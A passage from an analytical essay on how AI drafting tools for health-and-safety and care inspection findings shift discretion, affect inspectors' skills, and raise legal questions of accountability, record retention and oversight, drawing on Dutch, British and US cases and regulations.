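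Recording owners' attitudes also carries risks. Of the 17 Dutch inspectors, eight believed that bad businesses outnumbered good ones, while four believed the opposite. An inspector from the first group might describe a nervous owner as "uncooperative". The model would then probably write a sterner letter, and the next inspector would arrive expecting trouble. A note of what the owner did, such as fixing two of three faults within a week, would give the model and the next inspector more reliable information.

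Even a careful note can be wrong about what the owner understood. Mascini and van Wijk describe an inspector who used gestures to explain to the owner of a small Turkish supermarket how to store perishable food. The owner nodded at everything, and the inspector left satisfied. When van Wijk returned the next day, he learned that the owner spoke no Dutch and had understood none of it. If the inspector had recorded a warning, the next inspector would have found the food stored as before and could reasonably have treated the owner as having ignored advice. A drafting tool could have helped by translating the advice into Turkish before the inspector left.

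## Who holds discretion once a system writes the first version

The 23 Dutch food inspectors who chose eleven different responses to one written case all worked under the same law. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with people and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or penalties. Lipsky argued that because detailed rules never cover everything these officials meet, their daily decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If he was right, a tool that writes the first version of a finding could change who makes policy.

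### From the street to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argued that computers had already moved discretion in some agencies from the officials who handle cases to the people who design the software.

One of their examples is student grants in the Netherlands. Officials used to assess each applicant personally, and some made arbitrary decisions. They gave one woman less than a man would have received because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Computers took over the printing in the 1960s and gradually the assessment as well. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

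Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer who stopped a driver could give just a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. From 1990, a central agency's computers sent out fixed fines, mostly based on photographs from roadside cameras.

Bovens and Zouridis call the stage at which officials work through a computer "screen-level" bureaucracy, and the stage at which software decides routine cases "system-level" bureaucracy. The software's designers have to settle what vague terms in the law mean, which makes them policy makers even though they never meet an applicant. They can also get the law wrong. In one case, an administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses.

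The change also had advantages, since software can't see who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would extend to work such as nursing or policing. They noted that automation is easiest where the law has an if-then form. The trench case only partly fits that form. A program can easily test for "over five feet deep and unsupported", but not for whether the foreman could have known about the hazard. A drafting tool therefore resembles the screen-level stage, in which a person still signs but starts from what the computer proposes.

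Bovens and Zouridis revised the thesis with van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). They found that Dutch computers by then decided about 90% of income tax returns and had decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014. They also counted data analysts, whose work influences which cases officials check, among the people who hold discretion. Agencies had once commissioned a single large system, but they found that small teams of developers had begun to propose and build changes continually, though managers still had to approve them. In both the tax and the benefit system, even the IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules, because colleagues had added to the software for years.

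The chapter also reports contrary research. Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that staff keep their discretion and that computers merely hide it. Reports and management data replace the personal contact through which lawyers and managers used to learn how staff made decisions. A 2004 study of inspectorates found that digital enforcement systems narrowed inspectors' freedom, but that inspectors acted strategically to protect it. Aurélien Buffat has objected that the thesis is too deterministic because it assumes discretion shrinks as soon as an agency installs the technology. Digital tools can also give officials more time and knowledge to use their discretion well.

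For inspection findings, the most serious concern seems to be that a fluent draft conceals whether the inspector thought hard about the foreman or not at all.

### Where the choices can go

An inspector who writes a finding by hand makes many choices at the desk. When a tool writes the first draft, those choices can be made in at least five other places, some of them much easier to observe than others.

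An inspector who learns that the tool turns almost every recorded remark into a sentence might leave Worker B's account of the foreman's order out of the notes, because it would complicate a strong case. Another might leave out Worker A's estimate to spare a contractor who seems to be trying. Without the tool, both could have written everything down and weighed it later. A supervisor who compared the draft with the notes would find that they matched. Only a recording, or someone who was at the trench, could reveal what was missing.

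A developer who wants more readable reports might tell the model to avoid qualifiers. The next day, "I think" could disappear from trench findings across the agency, even though nobody had decided to lower the standard of proof. An inspector who noticed one missing "I think" would probably attribute it to chance. The developers could detect the pattern by running the same notes through the old and new prompts, but outsiders would need access to both prompts to do the same.

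At Ofsted, the house-style prompts could still remove a doubt that the drafting prompts had kept. Ofsted also expects to rewrite the prompts when it changes models. Its public record describes what the prompts do but does not reproduce them.

In default severity wording, a few words can determine whether a sentence describes a risk at all. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, explains this to staff who write its enforcement guidance. Its *Appendix* accepts people working right beside an unfenced excavation two meters deep as an example of a probable serious injury, but rejects "An unfenced excavation, 2 metres deep" because that describes a hole with nobody near it.

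A template could fill in who was in danger and how likely an accident was. If every trench draft begins "Employees in the excavation were likely to suffer fatal injuries", the sentence fits the two men at the roadside but may not fit a worker who entered a trench for a minute to fetch a shovel. A tired inspector might leave it in anyway, and under OSHA's system a higher likelihood of an accident can raise the penalty. Headquarters could check for this by comparing gravity ratings before and after the tool arrived, though a rise might also mean that trenches had become more dangerous. An employer can't make that comparison because it sees only its own citation.

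If inspectors can accept a draft without explanation but need a supervisor's permission to change it, part of the decision passes to the supervisor. A Dutch system called INSPECT worked roughly this way. Inspectors entered their observations, the system produced a verdict that could include a fine, and inspectors could depart from it only if a supervisor agreed. Under such a rule, an inspector at a trench who believed that the foreman had ordered the crew to stay out would have to persuade an area director who had never met the foreman. Some inspectors wouldn't bother, and the agency's count of requests for permission would miss those cases. Strict control over changes also gives inspectors a reason to exercise their discretion earlier, in their notes, where the supervisor can't see it.

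**The appeal.** When a Dutch driver appeals against a camera fine, the prosecutor who examines the case is the first person to exercise judgment about it. Similarly, if the inspector and the director both signed a draft trench citation without much thought, the first person to weigh Worker B's statement might be a judge. This is the most visible of the five stages because both sides and the tribunal can observe it. But it covers only employers who contest, so a small contractor who pays the penalty to avoid hiring a lawyer never gets that review.

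A decision may stay on record even after a successful appeal. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff could not always delete a retracted decision from the Dutch systems and had to attach a note that it was wrong. If something similar happened to an overturned trench citation, the next inspector might see a past violation before seeing the note.

### Dutch inspectors and INSPECT

The most direct evidence on how such systems affect inspectors comes from De Boer and Raaphorst's *Automation and discretion* (2021), which analyzed survey answers given in autumn 2018 by 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer safety authority. Of these inspectors, 82 worked with INSPECT.

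Inspectors who used INSPECT reported applying rules somewhat more strictly. They also reported giving more weight to other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors, which the researchers had not expected. There was no clear difference in how much inspectors explained the rules or considered a business's circumstances. Users felt they had less discretion, but this feeling did not account for their stricter approach.

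The differences were well under one point on ten-point scales. Those for perceived discretion and for other people's opinions were statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The survey measured perceived discretion with a single question, about whether the agency's enforcement policy felt like a harness. It also took place at one point in time, and inspectors were not randomly assigned to the system, so those who used it may already have been stricter. INSPECT applied programmed rules and did not write prose with a language model. The responsible minister stopped its development in April 2019 because of high costs and poor project management.

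De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the system may have nudged inspectors toward the rules simply because they had to enter their observations in it. If so, software can change how inspectors enforce without making them feel constrained, and a regulator that asked inspectors whether they still felt free to decide would learn little about how a drafting tool affected their findings.

### Boston restaurants and Gujarat factories

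Two field experiments tested the value of discretion itself. Both concern which sites to visit, not what to write about them.

In early 2016, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues asked restaurant inspectors in Boston to rank the places they thought they should visit next (*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, 2019). The researchers mixed the inspectors' top choices with those of two algorithms and gave each inspector the combined list in random order. One algorithm used only the average number of violations at past inspections, while the other also used data from the review site Yelp.

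| Who chose the restaurant | Average violations found, weighted by seriousness | Share of top 20 choices inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 8.2 | 61% |
| Algorithm using past violations | 12.2 | 32% |
| Algorithm also using Yelp data | 12.7 | 31% |

The places the algorithms chose had about 50% more violations, yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. Inspectors may have had other aims, such as shorter journeys or catching up on overdue visits. In a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) checked for these and found little sign that the inspectors' choices served these aims better. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other objectives, but without improving outcomes.

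The algorithms are still an imperfect guide. A restaurant may have many past violations because a strict inspector used to visit it. The algorithms also chose restaurants with ethnic cuisine more often, which some inspection departments would regard as unfair. And the researchers could count violations only at restaurants that inspectors visited.

An experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, supported regulatory discretion (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). According to J-PAL's project summary of the same title, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants were assigned extra inspections at random, rather than by the regulator's choice. Inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly.

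The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Left to its own judgment, the regulator might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of enforcement. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

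The two results are compatible because they come from comparing discretion with different things. Inspectors can predict violations much better than chance and still do worse than a simple average of past inspections. The value of discretion therefore depends on what would replace it.

The Boston result is also a poor guide to how inspectors would treat drafts. An inspector can ignore a recommended restaurant by driving to a different one, but ignoring a draft takes more effort because someone has to replace text that is already in the file. Boston's inspectors overrode the software too often, at least if the goal was to find violations, whereas most of the doctors who reviewed drafted messages didn't correct them often enough.

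### HSE's published model

Regulators structured inspectors' choices long before they had language models. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* is a good example because anyone can read it and work through it by hand.

An inspector who used it at the trench would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Deal with any risk of serious injury at once, if necessary by prohibiting the work.
2. Rate the actual risk by its consequence and its likelihood. Two people in an unsupported trench face a probable risk of serious injury.
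3. Rate the "benchmark" risk, meaning the risk that would remain if the employer had complied with the law.
4. Look up the gap between the two in a table, which grades it as extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal.
5. Consider how authoritative the standard is. HSE expects stronger action when an employer ignores a rule set out in law than when there is little guidance to follow.
6. Adjust the resulting "initial enforcement expectation" for the employer's record and the public interest, then decide.

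HSE's example is an unguarded metal bar spinning on a lathe. The actual risk is a probable serious injury, and a proper guard would reduce the likelihood to nil, so the gap is extreme according to the table. The trench would get the same grade if a trench box would have made a serious injury practically impossible.

The model is meant to support judgment without replacing it. HSE says that a linear model can't capture every nuance and that managers must not artificially confine inspectors to it. In fatal accidents, prosecutions and some other cases, the inspector records the reasoning on a form. HSE's *Enforcement decision*, an undated set of answers for staff, requires the line manager to state whether they agree and to sign. Staff must record and explain any departure from the expected action. They must never apply the model to fit an action they have already chosen.

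A prompt can steer many of the same choices, but it does so differently:

| | HSE's model | A prompt in a drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | The developers, unless the agency publishes it |
| What the inspector sees | Each question and the possible answers | Finished sentences |
| How the inspector departs from it | By recording reasons for a manager to review | By editing the text, perhaps without giving a reason |
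| How the agency changes it | By issuing a new version | By editing a file, possibly with effect the same day |

It matters most that the inspector can see there is a choice to make. An inspector who picks "possible" over "probable" knows they have made a choice, and a manager can argue with them about it. If the draft already contains "employees were likely to be crushed", the inspector may not notice that the wording was a choice.

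Publishing the prompt would help, but it would not make the prompt equivalent to HSE's table. Two people who enter the same ratings in the table get the same gap, whereas the same prompt can produce different drafts, especially after a change of model. Readers therefore could not work out the prompt's effect from its text alone. They would also need examples of notes and the drafts that the tool made from them.

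HSE's approach is not fully open either. An employer can read the model, but HSE treats the completed forms as legally privileged and tells staff not to disclose them outside the organization. Despite the ban on working backward, inspectors can still choose the ratings that lead to the action they want. HSE acknowledges that assessing likelihood can be subjective. The model makes inspectors' choices easier to discuss within the agency but doesn't guarantee they are right.

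### What inspectors learn by writing

In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. They suggest that using computers to influence or replace officials' judgment can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Loss of skill is one way those professional and relational values could weaken among inspectors.

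Writing a finding teaches a trainee what to look for. A trainee writing the sentence about employer knowledge, with only "foreman arr. as I left" in the notes, realizes they never asked when the foreman was last at the trench. They have to make an awkward phone call, and next time they will probably ask before leaving. A tool that fills the gap with "the foreman was present" removes this chance to learn, but the trainee may learn sooner if the tool points out the gap.

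HSE designed its model partly to guide trainees, and it takes them through the questions one at a time. HSE also expects line managers who countersign the forms to build up a reliable picture of their team's decision-making skills. That would be harder if AI drafted the findings, because a trainee who understood the case and one who simply accepted the draft could hand in the same finding.

There is little direct evidence about inspectors' skills, but two recent studies of other professionals give reason for concern. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of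 patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The doctors were experienced, so the result suggests that even established skills can fade quickly. But the study was observational, and changes in workload or patients might explain some of the drop. It also measured how well people spot things, which makes it more relevant to MSHA's headset than to written drafts.

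The participants in the other study were in a position closer to a trainee's. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterward, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it do the work, though these subgroups were small. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show whether the gap would last through months of training.

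Some skills are not worth protecting. Decades ago, OSHA's stock texts spared inspectors from having to write legal descriptions, and few people would want trainees to write them again for practice. Knowing which question to ask the foreman before he leaves is worth protecting, because no one can find the answer in the file later.

Any loss of this skill may take years to appear in the findings, because most of today's inspectors learned by writing their own. A trial that uses only experienced inspectors could therefore overestimate how well an agency will catch errors ten years from now.

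## Who answers for a drafted finding when it is challenged

When an employer challenges a finding, the inspector who signed it usually has to explain it, even if a developer's prompt or a template supplied some of the words. No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal with an inspection finding that AI drafted. The law on findings that people wrote is therefore the best guide to how a tribunal would treat one.

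### Whose opinion the law requires

British and US safety laws both make someone's state of mind a condition for issuing a finding. Section 21 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, as given in *Improvement notices* (2011), lets an inspector order a person to correct a breach. The inspector must be "of the opinion" that the person is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to continue or repeat the breach. The notice must state that opinion, name the provision and give "particulars of the reasons why he is of that opinion".

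Under section 9(a) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Citations*, the agency issues a citation when the Secretary of Labor or an authorized representative "believes" that an employer has violated a requirement. The citation must "describe with particularity the nature of the violation". Section 104(a) of the Mine Act, in govinfo's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, uses the same two phrases. In practice, mine inspectors form that belief and issue citations themselves, while at OSHA the area director decides based on the inspector's file.

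None of these laws requires inspectors to write the finding themselves. An inspector who compares a draft with the notes and agrees with it holds the opinion it contains. An inspector who signs without reading is a harder case. At the trench, the inspector saw two people between unsupported walls and could have believed from that moment that the employer had broken the rule. Under the US wording, that belief may be enough even if the inspector never read the sentence about the foreman, because the belief concerns the violation and a model can supply the particulars.

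The British wording requires more, because the reasons in the notice have to be the inspector's own. If a model adds a reason the inspector never considered, the notice misstates why the inspector acted. The inspector could probably fix this by reading and accepting that reason before serving the notice.

For some mine citations, the inspector must judge the operator's conduct as well as believe that a violation occurred. If the inspector finds that the operator's "unwarrantable failure" caused a violation that could contribute significantly to a hazard, the inspector includes that finding in the citation. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure within 90 days, the operator has to withdraw miners from the affected area. If a model wrote "unwarrantable" because similar citations usually contain the word, the draft would include a judgment about the operator's conduct that the law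 assigns to the inspector.

HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices* tells British inspectors to cite only breaches they "genuinely believe there is evidence for" and not to add legal provisions as a "catch all". It also says they should record their reasons in a durable form, ideally in a notebook. An inspector who did this before opening an AI draft could show later that they had formed their opinion before reading it.

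An inspector's sincere opinion doesn't make a notice valid if it names the wrong failure. In *Chilcott v Thermal Transfer Ltd*, a case mentioned in HSE's guidance, the inspector faulted a company for having no method statement, a written plan for doing a job safely. The company had one, but the problem was supervision, because nobody had made sure that workers followed it. The court held that the notice could not stand. A model given the note "no method statement being followed" could easily make the same mistake.

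### When later evidence proves the inspector wrong

In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court settled what a tribunal reviews when an employer appeals against an inspector's notice. In April 2013, inspectors on an offshore installation judged that corrosion had made the stairways and gratings leading to the helicopter deck unsafe. One of them served a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that carries a risk of serious injury. Chevron later had the metal removed, and all of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged with a fire axe while checking how corroded it was.

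The Supreme Court held that an appeal is "not against the inspector's opinion but against the notice itself", so a tribunal can use evidence that emerges later, as long as it bears on the risk at the time of the notice. The inspector had argued that the tribunal should consider only what he knew, or should have known, when he served the notice. An English appeal court had taken that view in an earlier case.

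This makes the origin of the text less important. An employer with good test results doesn't have to prove that the inspector accepted the software's draft without thought, and an inspector who barely read the draft may still win if the danger was real. But the inspector's opinion still has some legal weight, because the court treated it as what brings a notice into existence, and everyone in the case agreed that tribunals should pay due regard to an inspector's expertise. If the inspector admits that the reasoning came from the software, the tribunal has less expertise to defer to.

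Lady Black, who wrote the judgment, added that new evidence of this kind implies no criticism of the inspector, who often has to act urgently on incomplete information. That is fair to an inspector who can't test steel during a visit, but it would be harder to excuse one whose own notes contradicted the notice.

A successful appeal may come too late to prevent the damage. An immediate prohibition notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it, and the inspector has no power to withdraw it. Breaching it is a crime even if the tribunal later cancels it. With an improvement notice, workers bear the consequences of delay, because an appeal automatically suspends the notice and the employer can wait to make the correction.

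### The trench inspector as a witness

In the United States, OSHA carries the burden of proof, so an inspector who testifies about the trench has to support each element of the citation. Suppose the final text includes the model's sentence that the foreman "was present during the inspection". The employer's lawyer asks when the foreman arrived, then has the inspector read out the note "Foreman arr. as I left". The inspector can concede that the sentence is wrong or defend it despite the note. Either answer makes the judge less likely to trust the rest of the testimony.

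A real trench case shows how much the notes can matter. *Judge Vacates Citation for Failure to Establish Exposure* (Rath and Idzik, 2026) describes OSHA's case against Pooler Enterprises, a subcontractor that dug a water-main trench in Penfield, New York. The trench was six feet four inches deep, according to the Review Commission (OSHRC) decision. Pooler conceded that the rule applied and that the trench had no cave-in protection, but disputed that any employee had been exposed to the danger.

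The inspector testified that two Pooler foremen had told him one of them had been in the trench before the inspection, testing water pressure. Under cross-examination he admitted that neither statement was in his field notes, and that he had not asked why anyone needed to enter the trench for the test. Pooler argued that the test could be done from outside. The judge found the inspector's testimony not credible, believed the foremen and vacated the citation.

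In that case, a drafting tool might have helped if it had checked the notes against the elements of a citation and flagged, while the inspector could still ask, that they didn't record any employee in the trench. It could also have done harm by writing "the pipe foreman entered the trench to test the line", which would have made the file look stronger without adding evidence. A recording of the interview would have helped more than a drafting tool, because the judge could have heard what the foremen said.

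OSHA also failed to prove employer knowledge, the weak point of the roadside case, in a trench case against a contractor called Davis, which was working on a water pipe in June 2020. The judge vacated the citation for that reason, in a decision published by OSHRC.

Rath and Idzik, lawyers for employers, advise companies to document the inspection as it happens, send more than one employee on the walkaround and bring more than one witness to the hearing. An inspector who relies on a drafting tool to make up for sparse notes may therefore face an employer who has a fuller record of the inspection.

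Detailed drafts could still make contests fairer. *Litigation by Ambush*, a law review article, argues that decisions have "construed into insignificance" the duty to describe violations with particularity, and that employers struggle to learn what OSHA alleges. An employer would know what to answer if the citation stated how deep the trench was, who was in it and what the foreman knew. If the model had invented any of those details, the employer could dispute the specific sentence.

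### Which records the employer can see

The employer's lawyer will want the inspector's notes, the AI draft and the edits made to it. Older decisions are a reasonable guide to all three, although none involved AI.

In OSHRC's *Frazee Construction Company* (1973), an inspector took notes during four visits to a trench in Colorado Springs, then wrote a report for his supervisor. OSHA proposed a $9,000 penalty. At the hearing, it refused to give the employer the notes or report, or to let the judge inspect them privately. The judge vacated the citation and the Commission agreed, calling the "obligation to produce the raw data from which a witness has testified" essential to testing a witness's memory and truthfulness.

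Workers' statements to the inspector get more protection. In *Massman-Johnson* (1980), a case about a worker's death, the judge ordered OSHA to hand over statements from prospective witnesses a few days before the hearing. OSHRC ruled that this was a mistake, because the government may withhold the identity of people who report violations, and even the tone of a factual statement can reveal who cooperated. The protection does not apply when disclosure is essential to a fair decision. Worker B's account of the foreman's instruction might meet that test, since it could help the employer.

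The closest case to a dispute over a machine draft is OSHRC's 2012 decision in *Secretary of Labor v. Stone & Webster Construction, Inc.* OSHA had withheld drafts of its violation worksheets under the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. The judge ordered disclosure because the worksheets recorded facts and made no policy. The Commission found this reading of the privilege too narrow, because deciding whether to cite an employer can also involve protected deliberation. It sent the case back for the judge to read the drafts privately. Purely factual passages generally fall outside the privilege, and an employer can overcome the privilege by showing sufficient need.

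This privilege is hard to apply to a draft that no person has yet read. The inspector's edits plainly reveal deliberation, but the raw output reveals nobody's thinking, except perhaps that of whoever wrote the prompt, so an employer could argue that it contains no frank exchange of views to protect. OSHA could reply that the draft is a recommendation to the area director like any other. A judge might well order OSHA to release the sentence about the foreman as fact but allow it to withhold a passage recommending a higher penalty.

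| Record | What it could show | Employer's likely access |
|---|---|---|
| Field notes | When the foreman arrived | Good once the inspector testifies |
| Worker B's statement | The instruction to stay out | Often delayed, to protect the worker |
| Unedited machine draft | Which sentences the inspector left alone | Unsettled, but better for facts than for opinions |
| Government lawyers' comments | Doubts about the case | Poor |

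The last row reflects another OSHRC case, from 2011. OSHRC noted that government lawyers had helped prepare and revise a draft when litigation was clearly coming, so the documents contained the lawyers' legal opinions. If an agency sent every machine draft through its lawyers for this reason, the process would be slow and a judge could recognize the motive.

### Police laws and Ofsted's first version

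Legislators have dealt with AI drafts more directly in policing. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to disclose AI use on every page of a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer and the author's certification but does not require agencies to keep the draft. Neither law appears to cover ordinary health and safety inspectors.

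Ofsted's arrangement for children's home reports is closer to California's, but it is a policy for a tool still in development rather than a statute.

| | California | Utah | Ofsted's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | On every page, naming the AI program | A disclaimer in the report | "Clear information" for people affected, with no set wording |
| Author's assurance | Signature that the officer reviewed the report and the facts are true | Certification that the author checked its accuracy | The inspector explicitly validates each section |
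| First draft | Kept as long as the report | No duty to keep it | Saved unedited as version 1 |
| Link to the evidence | Records who used the AI and which footage it drew on | No equivalent duty | Evidence stays in Ofsted's existing systems |

Ofsted keeps drafts from testing for six months. It lists a retention and deletion policy among the safeguards it still needs, so it is not yet clear how long it would keep version 1 in live use. If a home complained after Ofsted had deleted version 1, nobody could compare the two versions.

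Keeping the draft helps most when the inspector and employer disagree about where a sentence came from. If "was present during the inspection" appears in the machine's version, the inspector probably overlooked it. If the inspector added it, the employer has reason to ask why. The agency can also search many drafts for the same fault, which it can't do if it has only the final reports. It can't reliably recreate a lost draft by running the same notes through the AI again.

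There are reasonable objections to keeping the original draft alongside the final version. Having both gives lawyers more to argue about, including trivial edits. A draft may name a worker who spoke in confidence, or contain details of a child's life that the inspector rightly removed. Officials may also become less frank if they expect others to read their working papers, which is the concern behind the deliberative process privilege. The EFF reported in 2025 that Axon had designed its police tool, Draft One, not to store original drafts, partly to spare customers disclosure problems.

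The employer could also treat the machine's mistakes as the inspector's earlier account. California addresses this by providing that a draft other than the official report is not the officer's statement. The other objections are mostly reasons to limit who sees a draft, which an agency can do without deleting it. *Stone & Webster* depends on a judge being able to read the disputed drafts in private, which is impossible if the agency has thrown them away. It therefore seems better to keep drafts for at least as long as someone can challenge the finding, provided the agency also keeps the notes and a record of the model and prompt it used.

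### General duties on public bodies

US federal agencies also have duties before anyone contests a finding. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats an AI use as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. A use can still be high-impact if a person reviews the output. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users, provide for human oversight and offer people affected a way to appeal.

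Whether a drafting tool counts as high-impact depends on the meaning of "principal basis". OSHA could say that the basis of a trench citation is the inspector's evidence and that the model only puts it into words. An employer could answer that the model's account of the foreman's movements supplied the proof of knowledge, and that the citation binds the company. The employer's argument is stronger when inspectors change less of the draft. But an agency has to test the tool to learn how much they change, and the memo requires testing only after the agency has decided that the tool is high-impact.

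Kuppa's *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* explains how the Labor Department decides whether an agency may use an AI system. The chief AI officer's staff analyze each proposed use with the agency, then consult offices including civil rights, privacy and the department's lawyers. If the agency and the AI office can't agree, the agency may not go ahead. The plan also calls for an outside audit when the AI office helped develop the system. For everyday use of generative AI, guidelines tell staff to "validate and verify content", but they don't specify how an inspector should do that or what record should show it.

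The same memo applies to the tribunal, the Review Commission. The Commission lists its AI uses on a page titled OSHRC's *Super Intelligence*, the term it uses there instead of AI. It also reports there that it has no active waivers from the memo's requirements.

A tool that only drafts administrative findings probably falls outside the strictest rules that the EU's AI Act sets for public bodies. Those rules cover the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which does not name labor inspectorates. The entry on employment covers tools for recruiting and managing workers. The entry on law enforcement includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, which could matter in countries where labor inspectors investigate crimes.

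Even a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules under article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Examples include narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improving the result of something a person has already done. The exemption is not available if the system profiles people. An EU inspectorate that, like Ofsted, made inspectors enter their judgment first would have a reasonable argument for the exemption. One that used a headset to propose violations during the visit would not, though it would need the exemption only if that use was listed.

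Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties would let an inspector reject a draft, but they do not require anyone to show that inspectors catch its errors.

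### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to worry about rules that make whoever signs a finding answerable for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that people in automated systems can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology, even when they had limited control over what it did. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where operators had to make sense of automated systems during an emergency.

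The trench inspector has much more control than those operators. The inspector doesn't have to approve a citation within seconds, and can delete any sentence or write the finding from scratch. Having someone answer for the text is also useful, because a person who expects to testify has a reason to read it. An agency that blamed the software for every mistake would be worse for both employers and workers.

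But the inspector's control depends on having time, and managers decide how much time inspectors get. If an office expects 15 findings a day, the inspector who signs them has formal control over each but little chance to check them. When a judge vacates a citation, the agency loses the case, and any finding that the testimony was not credible falls on the inspector. The person who set the quota and the developer whose prompt removed "I think" will usually not be at the hearing. Elish's account therefore fits a hurried inspectorate much better than one that gives its staff time to check.

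Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people often can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that such policies make faulty systems appear acceptable. He proposes shifting the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that justification.

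People sometimes do review drafts well, as the small trial with radiologists showed, but that is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency with good evidence could present it. A stronger objection is that public approval for every tool would be slow, and an agency might find it easier to let inspectors use a general chatbot without telling anyone. It would make sense to reserve the full procedure for tools that influence findings with legal force, and to require less for a tool that fixes spelling. The fact that doctors missed planted errors is reason enough to want evidence before a regulator relies on a signature.

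### The standard FDA applied to Purolea

Regulators have already told a company what they expect of people who use AI to write official documents. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, and found insects, filth, and drugs released without proper testing. The owner told them the company had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and production records.

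In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA stated that a company using AI this way "must review the AI generated documents" for accuracy and compliance with the rules, and that failing to do so was itself a violation. If Purolea resumes production, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for these duties.

NutraIngredients reports that the letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI (*FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper describes it as the first to fault a manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties (*FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing*, 2026).

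One exchange in the letter shows that reviewing a document may not reveal what it omits. Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing in advance that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent never told her. She could have read every page the agent wrote without finding a mistake on that point, because the requirement was missing, as Worker B's statement was.

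On paper, some regulators would meet the standard FDA applied. Ofsted plans to have the inspector validate each section before the report goes through quality assurance. OSHA has an area director review the file before issuing a citation. The Labor Department's instruction to verify content is weaker because it doesn't identify anyone who must clear a document before use.

FDA's own practice is harder to judge because the agency has not said publicly how its staff check AI output used for warning letters about promotional material, or what record they keep. A company that receives such a letter can't inspect FDA and ask to see the review, as FDA's investigators did at Purolea. DLA Piper advises manufacturers to document how, when and where qualified people reviewed AI output. A regulator that did the same could use its own records to show how its staff reviewed a challenged finding.

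### Workers and residents with nothing to contest

All of these procedures start with a written finding, so a worker has nothing to challenge if the draft left the hazard out. Under section 10 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, employees can contest only the time a citation allows for correction. Open Casebook's *Challenging citations* calls their rights "very limited" if the employer does not contest. The two workers could argue that ten days is too long to wait for a trench box, but they could not ask the Review Commission to add a violation that the inspector never cited.

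Miners have slightly stronger rights. Their representative can accompany the inspector and receives a copy of the proposed penalty. If miners request an inspection because of a danger and the agency decides there is no violation, it has to notify them. They then know that somebody looked and decided against a finding, and they can ask what the inspector saw.

People in care are often in a weaker position than providers to challenge a report. Ofsted's public record on its drafting tool mentions a formal complaints process through which providers can challenge a children's home report, but no route for the children. A nursing home can dispute a deficiency, but if the report omits a resident's bedsore, the resident has no finding to challenge. The resident may still be able to complain to the regulator or sue the home, but only if somebody realizes what the inspectors missed.

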